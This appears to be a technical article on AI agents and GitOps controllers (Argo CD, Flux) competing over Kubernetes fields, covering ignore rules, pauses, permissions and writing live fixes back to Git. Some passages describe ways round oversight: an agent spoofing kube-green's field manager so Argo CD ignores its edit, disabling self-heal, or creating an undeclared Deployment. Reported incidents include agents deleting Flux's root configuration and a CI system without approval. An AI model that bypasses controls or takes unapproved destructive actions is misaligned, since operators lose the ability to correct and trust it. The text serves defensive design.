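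Google's advice for finding the other writer is to stream the object's YAML and compare successive versions with a file comparison tool:

```
kubectl get deployment checkout -n shop --watch -o yaml --show-managed-fields
```

The last option is an addition to Google's command. It displays the ownership record, which kubectl hides by default, so each version also shows which field manager wrote the value.

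Sometimes both writers belong to the same GitOps tool. Two Argo CD Applications can declare the same Deployment with different replica counts, and by default Argo CD applies both. The sync option `FailOnSharedResource=true` makes the sync fail if another Application has already applied the object. Config Sync checks for such conflicts between its own reconcilers and reports errors for all the RootSync and RepoSync objects involved.

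### Leaving the field out of Git

A team can stop the overwriting by changing Git to match the value that the other writer sets, but this doesn't work for an autoscaler because the replica count it sets keeps changing. The usual advice has therefore been to remove `replicas` from the manifest, so that the GitOps controller has no replica count to compare.

Leaving `replicas` out of Git causes a problem when Kubernetes creates the Deployment. If the team rebuilds the cluster from Git during business hours, checkout starts with the default of one Pod and stays overloaded until the autoscaler has added more.

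Deleting the line from an existing manifest is also risky. Argo CD's default sync method resets the count to 1. In Flux, the value stays if the autoscaler wrote the field last, because the autoscaler then owns it. If Flux has just corrected the count, Flux owns the field and deletes it on the next apply. After a reset or deletion, the autoscaler soon raises the count again, but Kubernetes may already have stopped most of the Pods, so it is best to merge that commit when traffic is low.

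Deleting a field from the manifest in Git can sometimes stop the overwriting without causing harm. For example, cert-manager, a program that manages TLS certificates, writes a certificate into a field called `caBundle`. If the manifest sets that field to an empty value, Flux and cert-manager overwrite each other every time Flux reconciles, until someone deletes the empty line from the manifest.

Google also suggests that maintainers of the second writer have it send patches instead of updates. An update sends back the whole object, so it can overwrite fields the writer never meant to touch. An agent that exports checkout's YAML, changes one line and resubmits the file can cause the same problem.

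### Argo CD's ignore rules

In Argo CD, the setting `ignoreDifferences` leaves named fields out of the comparison. For checkout's replica count, the Application would contain:

```yaml
spec:
  ignoreDifferences:
  - group: apps
    kind: Deployment
    name: checkout
    jsonPointers:
    - /spec/replicas
  syncPolicy:
    syncOptions:
    - RespectIgnoreDifferences=true
```

Without the last line, the rule affects only the comparison, and Argo CD still applies Git's value whenever it syncs the object. *The Argo CD Ownership Conflict* warns that with such a rule, a new replica count in Git no longer reaches the cluster. That is true of a commit that changes only the count, because the application still appears as "Synced" and no automated sync starts. But a commit that changes the image starts a sync, which also applies Git's `replicas: 3`. If the team released checkout 1.8.3 under heavy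 load, the sync would cut six Pods to three. With kube-green, a commit merged at 22:00 would start the test environment again.

With `RespectIgnoreDifferences=true`, Argo CD also leaves the field unchanged during a sync. The option has no effect when the object doesn't exist yet, so Argo CD still creates it with the count set in Git.

A rule can also select fields with an expression in jq, a query language for JSON, or by field manager. A jq expression can pick out a list item by its content, such as a container that an admission program adds to every Pod. If the rule names a field manager, Argo CD ignores every field that manager owns. *The Argo CD Ownership Conflict* recommends the field manager method to most kube-green users. kube-green uses server-side apply under its own manager name and claims only the fields it changes, so a manual `kubectl scale` would still count as drift. The team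 also has to turn on server-side apply in Argo CD, and the method depends on kube-green keeping the same manager name and behavior, which neither project guarantees.

Under this rule, replica changes in Git may not take effect during the day, although the post says they should. kube-green restores the count each morning with another write, and if the ownership record still lists kube-green afterwards, Argo CD will keep ignoring the field. A team can test this by changing the count in Git one afternoon and checking whether Argo CD applies it.

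Field managers are also just names that writers give themselves. An agent could use the `--field-manager` option of `kubectl patch` to write under kube-green's name, and Argo CD would ignore the edit. A rule of this kind prevents accidental conflicts but doesn't stop a writer from deliberately bypassing it.

Teams can set ignore rules for a single object, for one Application or, in Argo CD's own settings, for everything it manages. If an engineer adds `/spec/replicas` to those global settings to stop one conflict, Argo CD stops detecting drift in the replica count of every Deployment it manages.

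### Flux's ignore rules

Until recently, Flux users had to turn off drift correction for a whole Kustomization or exclude the entire object. Flux 2.9, released in June 2026, added rules for single fields:

```yaml
spec:
  ignore:
  - paths:
    - /spec/replicas
    target:
      kind: Deployment
      name: checkout
```

If a rule has no `target`, it covers every object in the Kustomization. For each ignored field, Flux looks at the ownership record and does one of two things:

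- Strip: if another writer owns the field through server-side apply, Flux removes the field from its own request and gives up ownership. This would happen with kube-green.
- Adopt: if no other writer owns the field through server-side apply, Flux copies the live value into its request. The value stays, and Flux remains an owner of the field.

The agent's `kubectl scale` leads to the adopt case because kubectl makes that change as an ordinary update. With the rule in place, Flux would copy the agent's replica count of 6 into its own request each time it reconciles.

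Flux's rule covers both the comparison and the apply, unlike Argo CD's rule on its own. Flux uses Git's value when it first creates the Deployment, so a team can commit a sensible starting count, such as 10, and let the autoscaler adjust it from there. After that, a new value in Git doesn't reach the live object while another controller owns the field. The adopt case should block it too, because Flux sends the live value instead of Git's. Engineers who edit the count in Git and see a clean reconciliation may think they have changed the live count. `flux diff kustomization` follows the same rules, so it shows in advance what Flux will do.

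### What an ignore rule leaves open

A rule that names a field path doesn't limit who can write to the field. If the agent sets the checkout Deployment to 20 replicas, the autoscaler soon brings the count back to 6, so it still controls the field. But the autoscaler stops adjusting a Deployment with 0 replicas, which Kubernetes treats as a deliberate shutdown.

Suppose the agent scales checkout to 0 to stop a stream of failed payments while it investigates, and then its session ends. The autoscaler does nothing, and the ignore rule keeps Flux or Argo CD from restoring the 3 replicas. Argo CD shows the application as "Synced", and as healthy because the Deployment requests no Pods and has none. Without the rule, Flux would have restarted the service within 10 minutes. A team that ignores `replicas` should therefore have an alert for a Deployment with no Pods.

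Ignoring a field by manager name exempts fewer changes from reversal than ignoring it by path. Another remedy needs no exception but takes more work. Argo CD can run a plugin when it renders manifests, and *The Argo CD Ownership Conflict* sketches one that reads kube-green's schedule and writes `replicas: 0` into the manifest at night. The desired state then changes with the time of day, and Argo CD itself scales the Deployment down. Because Argo CD caches what it renders for each commit, a scheduled task has to force a fresh rendering at 20:00 and 07:00. A bug in the plugin affects every Application that uses it.

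Turning off self-heal stops the repeated overwriting too, but Argo CD then no longer corrects any other live edits in the Application. Sync windows, which block syncs at set times, also work for kube-green.

### An agent as the second writer

There seems to be no published case of an AI agent and a GitOps controller repeatedly overwriting each other, and no benchmark task built around that situation. The rest of this section is based on how the controllers work, conflicts between controllers, and how agents behave in clusters without GitOps.

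The conditions for such a loop are fairly common. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026), a paper on repairs made through Git, lists changing the live cluster directly as one of two ways existing agent tools work. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, tested agents on 90 failures in live Kubernetes clusters, and the agents repaired them with kubectl. Stratus, an operations agent, used `kubectl patch` for 39–41% of its write commands. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex more often used `kubectl rollout`, which restarts a Deployment.

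An autoscaler repeats the same write each time the GitOps controller reverts it, but an agent may try something else. Suppose an agent scales checkout to 6 replicas, gets the reply `deployment.apps/checkout scaled`, and later finds 3 replicas. It could conclude that the command failed and run it again, or decide that its diagnosis was wrong. In *SREGym*, agents aren't told whether their diagnosis is correct, but they often realize that it is wrong when the failure persists. Stratus, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without added noise, made an average of 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

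With self-heal on, the controller reverses even a correct repair to a declared field, so the failure persists and the agent gets the same signal as after a wrong diagnosis. The agent then seems likely to make more attempts, but Clark and colleagues didn't test this. Their figures come from clusters where nothing reversed the repairs.

The outcome would also differ between controllers. In one *SREGym* problem, a service lacks an environment variable it needs. As with `LOG_LEVEL`, if Git doesn't mention the variable, an agent's fix with kubectl stays under Argo CD but disappears at Flux's next pass. `kubectl rollout` restarts Pods by adding a timestamp to the Pod template. Argo CD leaves the timestamp alone, while Flux should remove it, which would replace all the Pods again.

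An agent that keeps trying will eventually make a change that the controller doesn't compare with Git, and that change will stay. For example, it could create a second Deployment that runs the same image, and neither controller would change or remove it. With the right permissions, it could also turn off self-heal in the Application. This can happen without any intent to evade Argo CD, because the agent keeps trying after each reversal until something works. The team then has a working service with an extra Deployment that nobody declared, which is harder to clean up than a wrong replica count.

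### How long a persistent agent's value stays live

Suppose the agent sets 6 replicas again after each correction. Argo CD's growing self-heal delays affect how long each edit lasts. Argo CD measures these delays from the end of the previous sync, not from the agent's edit. The first correction after an ordinary sync has no delay, and the growing delays begin with the second.

If the agent needs 30 seconds to notice each correction and run the command again, and syncs themselves take no time, the first ten minutes look like this:

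| Correction | Minimum gap since last sync | Agent sets 6 | Argo CD resets to 3 | Six replicas live for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 s | 0 s | a moment |
| 2 | 2 s | 30 s | 30 s | a moment |
| 3 | 6 s | 60 s | 60 s | a moment |
| 4 | 18 s | 90 s | 90 s | a moment |
| 5 | 54 s | 120 s | 144 s | 24 s |
| 6 | 162 s | 174 s | 306 s | 132 s |
| 7 | 300 s | 336 s | 606 s | 270 s |

From then on, every round lasts 300 seconds, and the agent's value is live for 270 of them, or 90% of the time. Over the first hour, it is live for 52 minutes. If the agent takes *r* seconds to react, its long-run share is (300 − *r*) ÷ 300, for *r* below 300. If it reacts after two minutes, its value is live 60% of the time in the long run and for half of the first hour. If it takes five minutes or more, its value is almost never live, because the gap has always passed by the time it writes.

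Argo CD's change thus stays in place if the other agent stops after three or four quick tries, but is mostly overwritten if the agent keeps trying. The delays limit the load that an endless conflict puts on the cluster, but they also mean that the live state matches Git for only a small part of the time. The autoscaler reacts within 15 seconds, so by the same arithmetic its 6 replicas would be live at least 95% of the time, with a short loss of capacity about every five minutes.

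The series restarts only after an ordinary sync, which a new commit or a person can trigger. A quiet period doesn't restart it. An option that once set such a period still exists, but Argo CD's source code marks it as deprecated and without effect. After a long run of overwrites, Argo CD still corrects a single edit at once if the last sync was more than five minutes ago, but a second edit soon afterwards can remain for almost five minutes.

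Argo CD counts self-heal attempts per Application, not per object. If an agent's repeated changes to `replicas` have raised the delay between attempts to 300 seconds, someone else's edit to a firewall rule in the same Application can also stay live for up to five minutes.

Flux doesn't increase the delay between repeated corrections. With a 10-minute interval, an agent that reacts in 30 seconds keeps its value live 95% of the time. With a 60-second interval, that drops to 50%. Config Sync's alarm might not go off either, because if each writer overwrites the other once every 30 seconds, they make only four updates a minute between them.

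If the agent and the controller keep overwriting the memory limit instead of the replica count, each round causes two rollouts, one for each value. At 12 rounds an hour, Kubernetes would start about 72 Pods an hour for the checkout service, which handles payments.

### What would tell an agent that Git manages an object

The cluster usually already records which tool manages an object. Objects that Argo CD applied have its tracking annotation, and Flux puts the name and namespace of the Kustomization in labels that begin with `kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io/`. `kubectl describe` and the YAML output show both, but the short table that `kubectl get` prints by default doesn't. Pods normally have neither the annotation nor the labels, so an agent that starts from a failing Pod has to look up the Deployment that owns it. The agent also has to know what the annotation or labels mean.

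The controllers' messages are easy to miss. When self-heal starts a sync, Argo CD records an event on the Application, usually in Argo CD's own namespace. An agent with access only to the shop namespace sees the Deployment scale down but not the reason.

An admission rule can also allow the edit and return a warning, which kubectl prints, instead of rejecting the edit as described earlier. For most edits, the rule can look for the tracking annotation. `kubectl scale` requests carry no annotations, so the rule has to match those by name or namespace. A tool that wraps kubectl for the agent could make the same check before it writes and return the name of the repository.

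*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a test framework in which a controller saves the cluster's state before an agent makes certain changes, then watches the service in the seconds that follow. If the service gets worse, the controller undoes the change and gives the agent a reason to read in its next step. This controller judges changes by their effect and doesn't use Git, but a GitOps set-up could send a similar message. A line such as "Argo CD reset replicas to 3, the value in Git" would remove the agent's main reason to retry.

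Written instructions take the least effort. pando85's *ArgoCD GitOps Workflow*, a set of working rules for a personal cluster, warns that someone testing with `kubectl apply` can mistake the reverted state for the result of their own change. It also corrects the assumption that Argo CD works on a slow cycle. The rules mention a "user" who can authorise exceptions during an incident, so they are probably meant for an AI assistant. Even with an exception, the matching change has to be in Git before the next self-heal cycle, which is a few seconds away at most, so in practice the commit has to come first.

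Instructions can also tell the agent when to stop editing. A reasonable rule is that if a value reverts once without explanation, the agent should suspect another writer, look for the tracking marks, and propose a commit instead of editing again. With Flux, the agent should check its change again after a full reconciliation interval.

Some designs avoid a second writer. CNCF's *Building a cluster aware AI agent with Kubernetes Argo CD and GitOps* (2026) describes an agent that runs inside the cluster, next to Argo CD, with read-only access. It can observe checkout and explain what it finds, but it can't make changes that Argo CD would reverse.

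*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) runs agents on a live cluster for 90 minutes at a time, starting a fresh process every 120 seconds. Each process has tools for scaling and configuration changes, and a workspace that keeps notes from earlier rounds. The agents rarely completed a repair while a fault was still active, even without a GitOps controller reversing their changes. With Argo CD and self-heal added, the same set-up could measure how many times an agent repeats a reversed edit before it looks for the cause, and whether its notes stop the next process from repeating it.

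## Keeping a live change: pausing the controller or updating Git

A change made outside Git can be the right one. Suppose a sale brings large orders, and checkout's memory use climbs to about 700 MiB. The limit in Git is 512Mi, so the operating system keeps killing the containers and payments fail. An agent finds the cause and raises the limit to 1Gi in the cluster. With self-heal on, Argo CD restores the 512Mi limit within seconds, before the first new Pod is ready. With Flux and a 10-minute interval, payments recover for a few minutes, then Flux restores the old limit, and the resulting rollout brings the outage back.

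Committing the higher limit is usually the better fix. Under the earlier assumptions, a reviewed commit takes six to seven and a half minutes to reach the Pods, and a direct push can take less than two. A live edit is more useful when nobody knows the right value yet. If the team tries three limits in turn, three reviewed commits take about 20 minutes, while three live edits take about three minutes to roll out. But the team can compare the limits only if the controller doesn't revert each one before they have tested it.

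### Pausing Flux

GitLab's *Incident Response*, a guide for services on the company's Runway platform, warns that Flux can undo ad-hoc fixes and so prolong an incident. It tells engineers to suspend the service's Kustomization, make the change, and then resume reconciliation. Suspending sets the Kustomization's `suspend` field to true. According to Flux's documentation, Flux then applies no new revisions and does not detect or correct drift.

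The pause covers every object in the Kustomization. If somebody deleted the claim checkout-reports during the pause, Flux would not recreate it. Flux can also pause reconciliation of a single object through a mark in its metadata. If the Deployment had this mark, Flux would stop changing or pruning it but would still reconcile the claim.

Other controllers keep running. GitLab's guide mentions the Vertical Pod Autoscaler, which adjusts Pods' memory allocation and could change the value that the agent is testing.

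A pause is also a live edit, so a controller can reverse it. Teams often keep a Kustomization's manifest in Git and have a parent Kustomization apply it. If the manifest contains `suspend: false`, the parent restores that value the next time it reconciles, and the pause ends. Flux's documentation therefore suggests removing the field from the manifest instead of setting it to false.

### Pausing Argo CD

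The simplest way to pause Argo CD is to turn off automated sync for the Application. Turning off only self-heal is not enough, because the next commit would still overwrite the limit. During the pause, the Application appears as OutOfSync. A manual sync is still possible and would also restore 512Mi.

Fyber's *2026 02 26 argocd statefulset incident* (2026) records a test of this pause on a live monitoring service. With automated sync off, an engineer changed the service's image. Argo CD showed OutOfSync, and the change was still there 15 seconds later, by which time self-heal would normally have reversed it. The engineer set the image back to the value in Git before turning automated sync back on. No Pod restarted during reconciliation, and the procedure took about two minutes.

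Argo CD's *Sync Windows* describes a scheduled pause. A window has a start time, a duration and a selection of applications. While a deny window is active, Argo CD blocks all syncs of those applications, including manual ones unless the window is configured to allow them. Argo CD syncs applications selected by an allow window only while such a window is active. If an allow window and a deny window overlap, the deny window takes precedence.

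A team can select the applications a sync window covers by name, namespace or cluster, and by default an application needs to match only one of these. A deny window that lists both the shop namespace and the production cluster would therefore pause every application on that cluster. Sync windows suit planned work, such as a nightly backup, better than emergencies. If a deny window runs from 22:00 to 23:00, a mistaken edit at 22:05 stays live for 55 minutes, and a revert commit merged at 22:05 also has to wait until 23:00 unless the window permits manual syncs.

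Pausing every application at once is more awkward. When a Red Hat customer asked for a system-wide pause, the closest existing method was a sync window in a global project that other projects inherit from. The customer called this "not workable" and described the situation as very dangerous.

### Pausing an Application that an ApplicationSet generates

Suppose the web shop runs checkout in five regions, and an ApplicationSet generates the five Applications from one template with automated sync on. An engineer turns off automated sync for one region, and it soon comes back on. Argo CD's *Controlling if/when the ApplicationSet controller modifies Application resources* explains that the ApplicationSet controller compares each Application with the template and patches it wherever the two differ, which undoes the pause. Once automated sync is on again, the memory limit goes back to 512Mi.

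The engineer therefore has to make or permit the pause in the ApplicationSet. Turning off automated sync in the template pauses all five regions. For more precision, the engineer can add an ignore rule to the ApplicationSet that exempts the sync settings of one named Application, or of all of them, from the comparison. This is listed in the documentation as one of the most common uses for such rules. The example there exempts the whole sync policy, so later changes to pruning or retries in the template would probably not reach the exempt Applications. A rule that covers only the automated sync field avoids this.

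Ignore rules are less reliable for lists. If an Application has two sources, the engineer could point one to a branch that contains the fix and add an ignore rule for that field. But if any other part of the list differs from the template, the controller replaces the entire list, and that source goes back to the old branch.

Like an ApplicationSet, a parent Application also reverses the pause if a team declares checkout's Application in Git and the parent applies it with self-heal on.

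### During the pause and on resuming

The methods differ in what they stop. This table assumes that the pause itself stays in place:

| Pause | What it covers | New commits | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux, `suspend` | Every object in the Kustomization | Not applied | Not detected or corrected |
| Flux, mark on one object | That object | Not applied to it | Not corrected |
| Argo CD, automated sync off | One Application | Applied only by a manual sync | Reported, not corrected |
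| Argo CD, deny window | Every matching application | Blocked; manual syncs only if permitted | Reported, not corrected |

Suspending a Kustomization also blocks unrelated changes to the resources it manages. If a colleague merges a security patch for checkout during the pause, the old version keeps running. When the pause ends, Flux applies all the changes merged in the meantime at once, which makes a fault in any one of them harder to find.

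If the fix isn't in Git when the controller resumes, the controller treats it as drift. Flux reconciles as soon as the Kustomization's settings change, without waiting for the next interval, and starts a rollout back to 512Mi. Argo CD with self-heal does the same within seconds. With self-heal off, the fix may last for weeks, until an unrelated release overwrites it and the outage returns.

The team can avoid this by merging the new limit before it ends the pause. Git and the cluster then both have 1Gi, so resuming replaces no Pods. The easiest mistake is forgetting to resume, because neither Flux's `suspend` field nor Argo CD's automated sync setting expires. A sync window does end by itself, but Argo CD then reverts the fix if nobody has committed it to Git.

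### The right to pause

The right to pause a controller is more powerful than the right to edit the cluster. An agent's mistake in a declared field lasts until the next correction, unless the agent can also pause the controller, in which case the mistake lasts until a person notices. Changing the tracked branch or adding an ignore rule can have the same effect. Teams should keep these rights separate from the agent's ordinary ones. During an outage, the agent can ask for a pause, and the engineer on duty can grant it, record the reason and set an end time.

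Argo CD's access-control reference, *RBAC Configuration*, describes separate permissions for updating an Application and for updating the objects it manages, so a team can let an agent change the objects without letting it change the Application. The permission to update an Application isn't divided further, so an account that can turn off automated sync can also change the tracked branch and the ignore rules.

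The right to start a sync is also separate from the right to override, which allows a user to apply manifests that aren't in the repository. Argo CD blocks such overrides while automated sync is on, but an account that has the override right and can pause the Application can get around this. By default, the sync right alone lets a user sync to a revision other than the tracked one. Version 3.2 added a setting that requires the override right for this, and the documentation recommends turning it on.

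Sync windows belong to the AppProject, so changing them requires the right to update projects. In Amazon's managed version of Argo CD, the Editor role has that right but by default cannot see any Applications, according to AWS's *Configure Argo CD permissions*. An Editor could presumably pause Applications that it can't see. A feature request at Red Hat would make sync windows separate objects with their own permissions.

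Argo CD's access rules apply only to requests made through Argo CD, so the team also has to withhold write access to Applications and Kustomizations in the Kubernetes API server. Kubernetes permissions cover whole objects, so an account that can suspend a Kustomization can also point it to another folder. Flux's pause for a single object is the hardest to restrict separately from ordinary edits, because it is a mark on the object itself. Anyone who can edit a Deployment can therefore exempt it from Flux, unless an admission rule rejects the mark.

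### Writing the change back into Git

To make the fix permanent, somebody has to put it in the declaration. For checkout, that means changing `512Mi` to `1Gi` in one file. This is harder when Helm or Kustomize generates the manifest, because the value may come from a file that the test clusters also use. It is harder still when an agent has changed a dozen things during an incident.

Researchers have tried to automate this step for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources such as networks and virtual machines from configuration files. Terraform doesn't run continuously, but applying the configuration also overwrites changes made outside it. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) presents NSYNC, a system that updates the configuration to match the cloud. The paper also reports, from interviews at a major cloud provider,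 that engineers bypass the configuration to repair incidents, tune performance and debug live systems.

NSYNC starts from the cloud provider's log of API calls, which records changes no matter which tool made them. It works in four stages:

1. It removes calls that only read data, repeated attempts, and details such as timestamps. In the largest test project, a log had about 3,700 events on average, of which about eight changed anything.
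2. A language model labels each remaining call as a create, delete, update, attach or detach, and names the resource.
3. Fixed rules reduce the calls to their lasting effect. If somebody attached a disk and later detached it, for example, the two calls cancel out.
4. An agent edits the Terraform files. It checks its work with a read-only report of the resources that still differ and where the code declares them, then reviews its own edits. It never deploys anything.

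NSYNC also keeps notes from successful runs for each project and uses them in later ones.

The researchers tested NSYNC on 372 cases from five public Terraform projects, which had between 47 and 1,930 resources. They took most of the changes from Amazon's operating guides and made them in real AWS accounts. They counted a patch as correct if Terraform, comparing it with the known right answer, planned no changes except registering the new resources. The baseline agent used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with general tools for editing files and running commands.

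| | NSYNC | Baseline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in at least one of three attempts | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Correct in a single attempt | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Average tokens per case | 0.47 million | 0.69 million |

The baseline used 1.47 times as many tokens. The 0.80 success rate matters more to a team than the 0.97, because the researchers had the answer and could recognise the correct patch among three. A team would not have the answer, and one patch in five would be wrong. The model dates from early 2025, so newer models may do better with either set of tools.

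The baseline agent sometimes decided to fix the drift by applying the old configuration, which would have undone the change it was supposed to record. Terraform's standard output encourages this mistake because it always proposes changing the cloud to match the files. NSYNC's report presents the same differences as changes to make to the code. Without that report, NSYNC's score on one project fell from 0.98 to 0.60.

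### Finding drift with unreliable tools

An agent can only write changes back to Git that it has found, and a faulty tool can hide one. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that allows for this by checking each property in more than one way. One agent reads the specification and picks a property to verify, and a second writes and runs a command to check it. The first agent may reach a conclusion only after a set number of different checks, normally two. For checkout's memory limit, the system might read the Deployment and then check the limit inside a running container.

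The researchers tested RIVA and a standard single agent on AIOpsLab, a benchmark from Microsoft Research, using the open model gpt-oss:120b. When they made one of the monitoring tools return an empty result without an error, the single agent solved 27.3% of the tasks and RIVA solved 50.0%. With working tools, the single agent solved 28.0% and RIVA solved 43.8%. RIVA never needed more than 17 steps, while a third of the single agent's runs with working tools reached the 45-step limit.

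Oddly, RIVA did better with a broken tool than with working ones, which may be partly due to chance, since the researchers ran each task only five times. The number of checks also has to suit the environment. With one check, RIVA did no better than the single agent, and with three it solved nothing, because the benchmark did not offer three different ways to check the same property. AIOpsLab's tasks are to detect incidents, locate faults and explain them, so the results provide little direct evidence about configuration drift.

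### From Terraform to Kubernetes

Yang and colleagues expect NSYNC's design to work with other configuration tools and clouds, but they tested only Terraform on AWS. Several parts of the problem are easier in Kubernetes. The API server holds every object in the cluster and a record of each object's field managers, whereas a cloud has no single list of its resources. A server-side dry run can also check a patched manifest without changing anything. Most of NSYNC's remaining failures came from Terraform's import step, which links an existing resource to the code. Argo CD and Flux don't need that step. If the team commits a manifest for checkout-tuning, the controller takes over the existing ConfigMap when it applies the manifest.

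Terraform may not run again for days, which leaves time to record a change, but a controller with self-heal on soon reverts it. A tool like NSYNC could then find the agent's 1Gi only in the API server's audit log, and only if that log includes the content of requests. It would also have to recognise the controller's later entry as an automatic reversal, or it would conclude that 512Mi is the lasting value. Pausing the controller before the edit is more reliable.

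RIVA is less useful for fields that Git declares, because Argo CD and Flux already compare those with the live state without a language model. It could help with changes that they don't compare, such as an undeclared object or a firewall rule in the cloud. Its method of checking twice would also suit an agent that relies on Argo CD's "Synced" status.

### Deciding which changes to keep

A difference between Git and the cluster doesn't show whether anyone wanted the change. NSYNC treats every drifted resource as a change to keep, and Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted from unwanted changes to future work. If an intruder opened a port in a firewall, NSYNC would write the open port into the code. With GitOps, this would be worse than leaving the drift alone, because the controller would reopen the port whenever an engineer closed it outside Git.

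The three reasons from the interviews are a useful start for deciding which changes to write back to Git. Incident repairs often belong there. After performance tuning, only the final value does, so checkout's manifest should get 1Gi and none of the limits the team tried before it. Debugging changes, such as the agent's `LOG_LEVEL=debug`, should usually be removed once the investigation ends. Deletions need special care because writing back the agent's removal of checkout-reports would take the claim out of Git, and the controller would stop recreating it.

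The audit log shows which account made the change, and a team can match the time against its incident record. If the account is unknown, or no incident was under way, the team has reason to reverse the change before investigating it. A known account doesn't prove that the change was right, because an agent with valid credentials can misread a fault or follow instructions that somebody planted in a log file.

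If the team decides to keep the change, it should commit it to Git with the reason, so that colleagues can review it like any other commit. A repair that works can still be a poor permanent setting. For example, if a leak caused the high memory use, a limit of 1Gi only delays the next crash. The manifest for checkout sets a memory limit but no separate memory request, so Kubernetes reserves the full limit for each Pod. Keeping 1Gi after the sale would raise the memory reserved for the three Pods from 1.5 GiB to 3 GiB, and other programs on the same nodes could not count on that memory.

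## AI agents that commit to the Git source of truth

Once an agent's commit reaches the tracked branch, the controller works to keep that change in place. If the commit causes damage and an engineer repairs it with kubectl, the repair is the change made outside Git.

### One bad limit in five clusters

Suppose the web shop has a separate cluster in each of its five regions, and all five read checkout's manifest from the same folder. The agent's commit lowering the memory limit from 512Mi to 128Mi reaches the tracked branch at 05:00, and by 05:05 all five clusters have replaced their Pods. Payments fail in every region when customers arrive.

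If an engineer uses kubectl to set the limit back to 512Mi in one cluster, Argo CD with self-heal on restores 128Mi before the first repaired Pod is ready.

Flux with a 10-minute interval produces a more confusing result. If the engineer patches all five clusters at once and they reconcile at independent times, the first cluster loses the fix after 1.7 minutes on average and the last after 8.3 minutes. In between, colleagues looking at different regions would disagree about whether the fix works.

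A single revert commit repairs all five clusters in the six to seven and a half minutes calculated earlier, while a live repair takes five patches and five pauses. But a bad commit also reaches every cluster that follows the branch. Flux (2026), in its guide to KubeCon in November, lists a talk from Nutanix about a commit that triggered a cascading delete of 39 production clusters. It is unclear from the listing whether a person or a program wrote the commit.

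### The Flux outage of 29 June 2026

In Blended Labs' outage, Flux deleted its own root configuration. According to the company's post, an AI coding agent wrote and pushed the commit responsible. The author had been working with the agent for about an hour. It would investigate a problem and propose a fix, and he would tell it to go ahead, a rhythm he calls "blinding".

The agent was looking into a service that kept failing to deploy when it noticed two blocks of YAML, in different files, with the same name and purpose. This had nothing to do with the failing service. The agent announced that it would remove one of the blocks, then committed and pushed the change before the author could press Escape. He wrote "wait, don't delete that", but Flux had already processed the commit. Blended Labs reproduces three entries from the Git history:

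- 12:12, a commit that adds a Helm repository for a component called arc
- 12:15, a commit that removes the "duplicate" `flux-system` Kustomization and adds a timeout to arc
- 12:19, a commit that restores the Kustomization

The cluster's list of services shrank from about a dozen to one. After the author applied the restored configuration by hand, the services resumed reconciling in under two minutes.

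The author credits GitOps for the quick recovery, and the Git history did show exactly what to restore. But the agent didn't need access to the cluster to cause the outage. It only had to push to the branch that Flux followed, and evidently no branch rule stopped it. Exempting the `flux-system` object from pruning would probably have kept it in the cluster.

### Pull request, automatic merge or direct push

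HelixML's *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026) describes how the company began requiring a person to merge its agent's changes after an accident. Its author gave Claude Code kubectl access to the production cluster just before his flight took off. By the time he was back online in the air, the agent had deleted the system that builds and tests the company's code. HelixML's agent can now read the repository, create a branch and open a pull request, but it can't push to the main branch or reach the cluster.

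The agent's first test was a 4 a.m. alert that a storage volume would be full within four days. The agent found the volume's size in a HelmRelease, checked the storage system's documentation and proposed increasing the size from 8Gi to 20Gi. It also warned that Helm might not update the existing claim, and included a manual command for that case. The author merged the pull request, and the volume went from 91.5% full to 37% without a restart.

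This is one success with a one-line change, reported by a company that sells an agent product. The post also overstates its case against kubectl by saying that the access has no granularity, because Kubernetes can let an account patch storage claims without letting it delete them.

With this arrangement, a bad change has to get past a reviewer. For checkout, the diff shows only that 512Mi becomes 128Mi, and a reviewer who doesn't know the program has no reason to object. The agent can help by including its evidence in the description. HelixML's example of a good description states the peak processor use over the last seven days next to the proposed limit. If checkout's agent had to do the same, the reviewer would see that it had measured memory only overnight.

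**The agent merges after automated checks.** HelixML plans to allow this for pull requests that change only a volume's size, once the agent has handled 50 of them correctly. Fifty successes are limited evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails 6% of the time would still complete 50 tasks without a failure about one time in twenty. Kubernetes lets a volume claim grow but not shrink, so reverting the commit would not bring back the smaller volume. The rule should limit how large the agent can make the volume.

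Automated checks stop only the mistakes that somebody has written a rule for. A revert can go through the same checks without waiting for a reviewer, unless a rule blocks it. For example, a rule against changing a memory limit by more than a factor of two would block the agent's change from 512Mi to 128Mi, but if the bad limit got in some other way, the rule would also block the revert to 512Mi.

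When the agent pushes directly, nothing checks the commit before the controller fetches it. The API server can still reject an invalid manifest, but 128Mi is valid. An engineer who can also push directly can revert the commit in 100 to 175 seconds under the earlier assumptions. The engineer should stop the agent first, because it could push again in the meantime.

| Arrangement | What can stop the 128Mi limit | What a revert costs |
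|---|---|---|
| A person merges the pull request | A reviewer who knows the program or asks for daytime measurements | A second review, in an incident |
| The agent merges after checks | A rule about large reductions | The running time of the checks |
| The agent pushes directly | Only an admission rule in the cluster | Little time, but somebody has to stop the agent |

### An older program that commits to Git

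Flux itself can commit to Git. Its image automation watches a registry for new images and updates the manifest when one appears. A team writes a policy, such as "the newest 1.8 version", and marks the field that Flux may change with a comment:

```yaml
image: checkout:1.8.2 # {"$imagepolicy": "flux-system:checkout"}
```

When someone publishes image version 1.8.3, Flux updates the tag and pushes a commit, either to the tracked branch or to another branch for review. Flux can change only marked fields, and only to values the policy allows, so the worst it can do is select a faulty image that fits the policy. An AI agent with push access has no such limits unless the team adds them.

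Image automation also shows how a program can undo a revert. If version 1.8.3 is broken and an engineer reverts the commit, 1.8.3 is still the newest version that fits the policy, so Flux commits it again. The engineer has to suspend the automation or change the policy before reverting. An agent that responds to alerts or runs on a schedule could also undo a revert. After the revert to 512Mi, checkout's agent might look at the next night's low memory use and propose 128Mi again, unless the repository records why the team rejected it.

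### The maintainers' case for Git and the objections to it

Prodan (2026), in *Vibe Coding Meets GitOps*, spoke about agents at the FluxCon EU conference in March. Flux maintainers make three main arguments for GitOps in clusters where agents work:

- Git is the agents' interface to production. They open pull requests instead of running kubectl.
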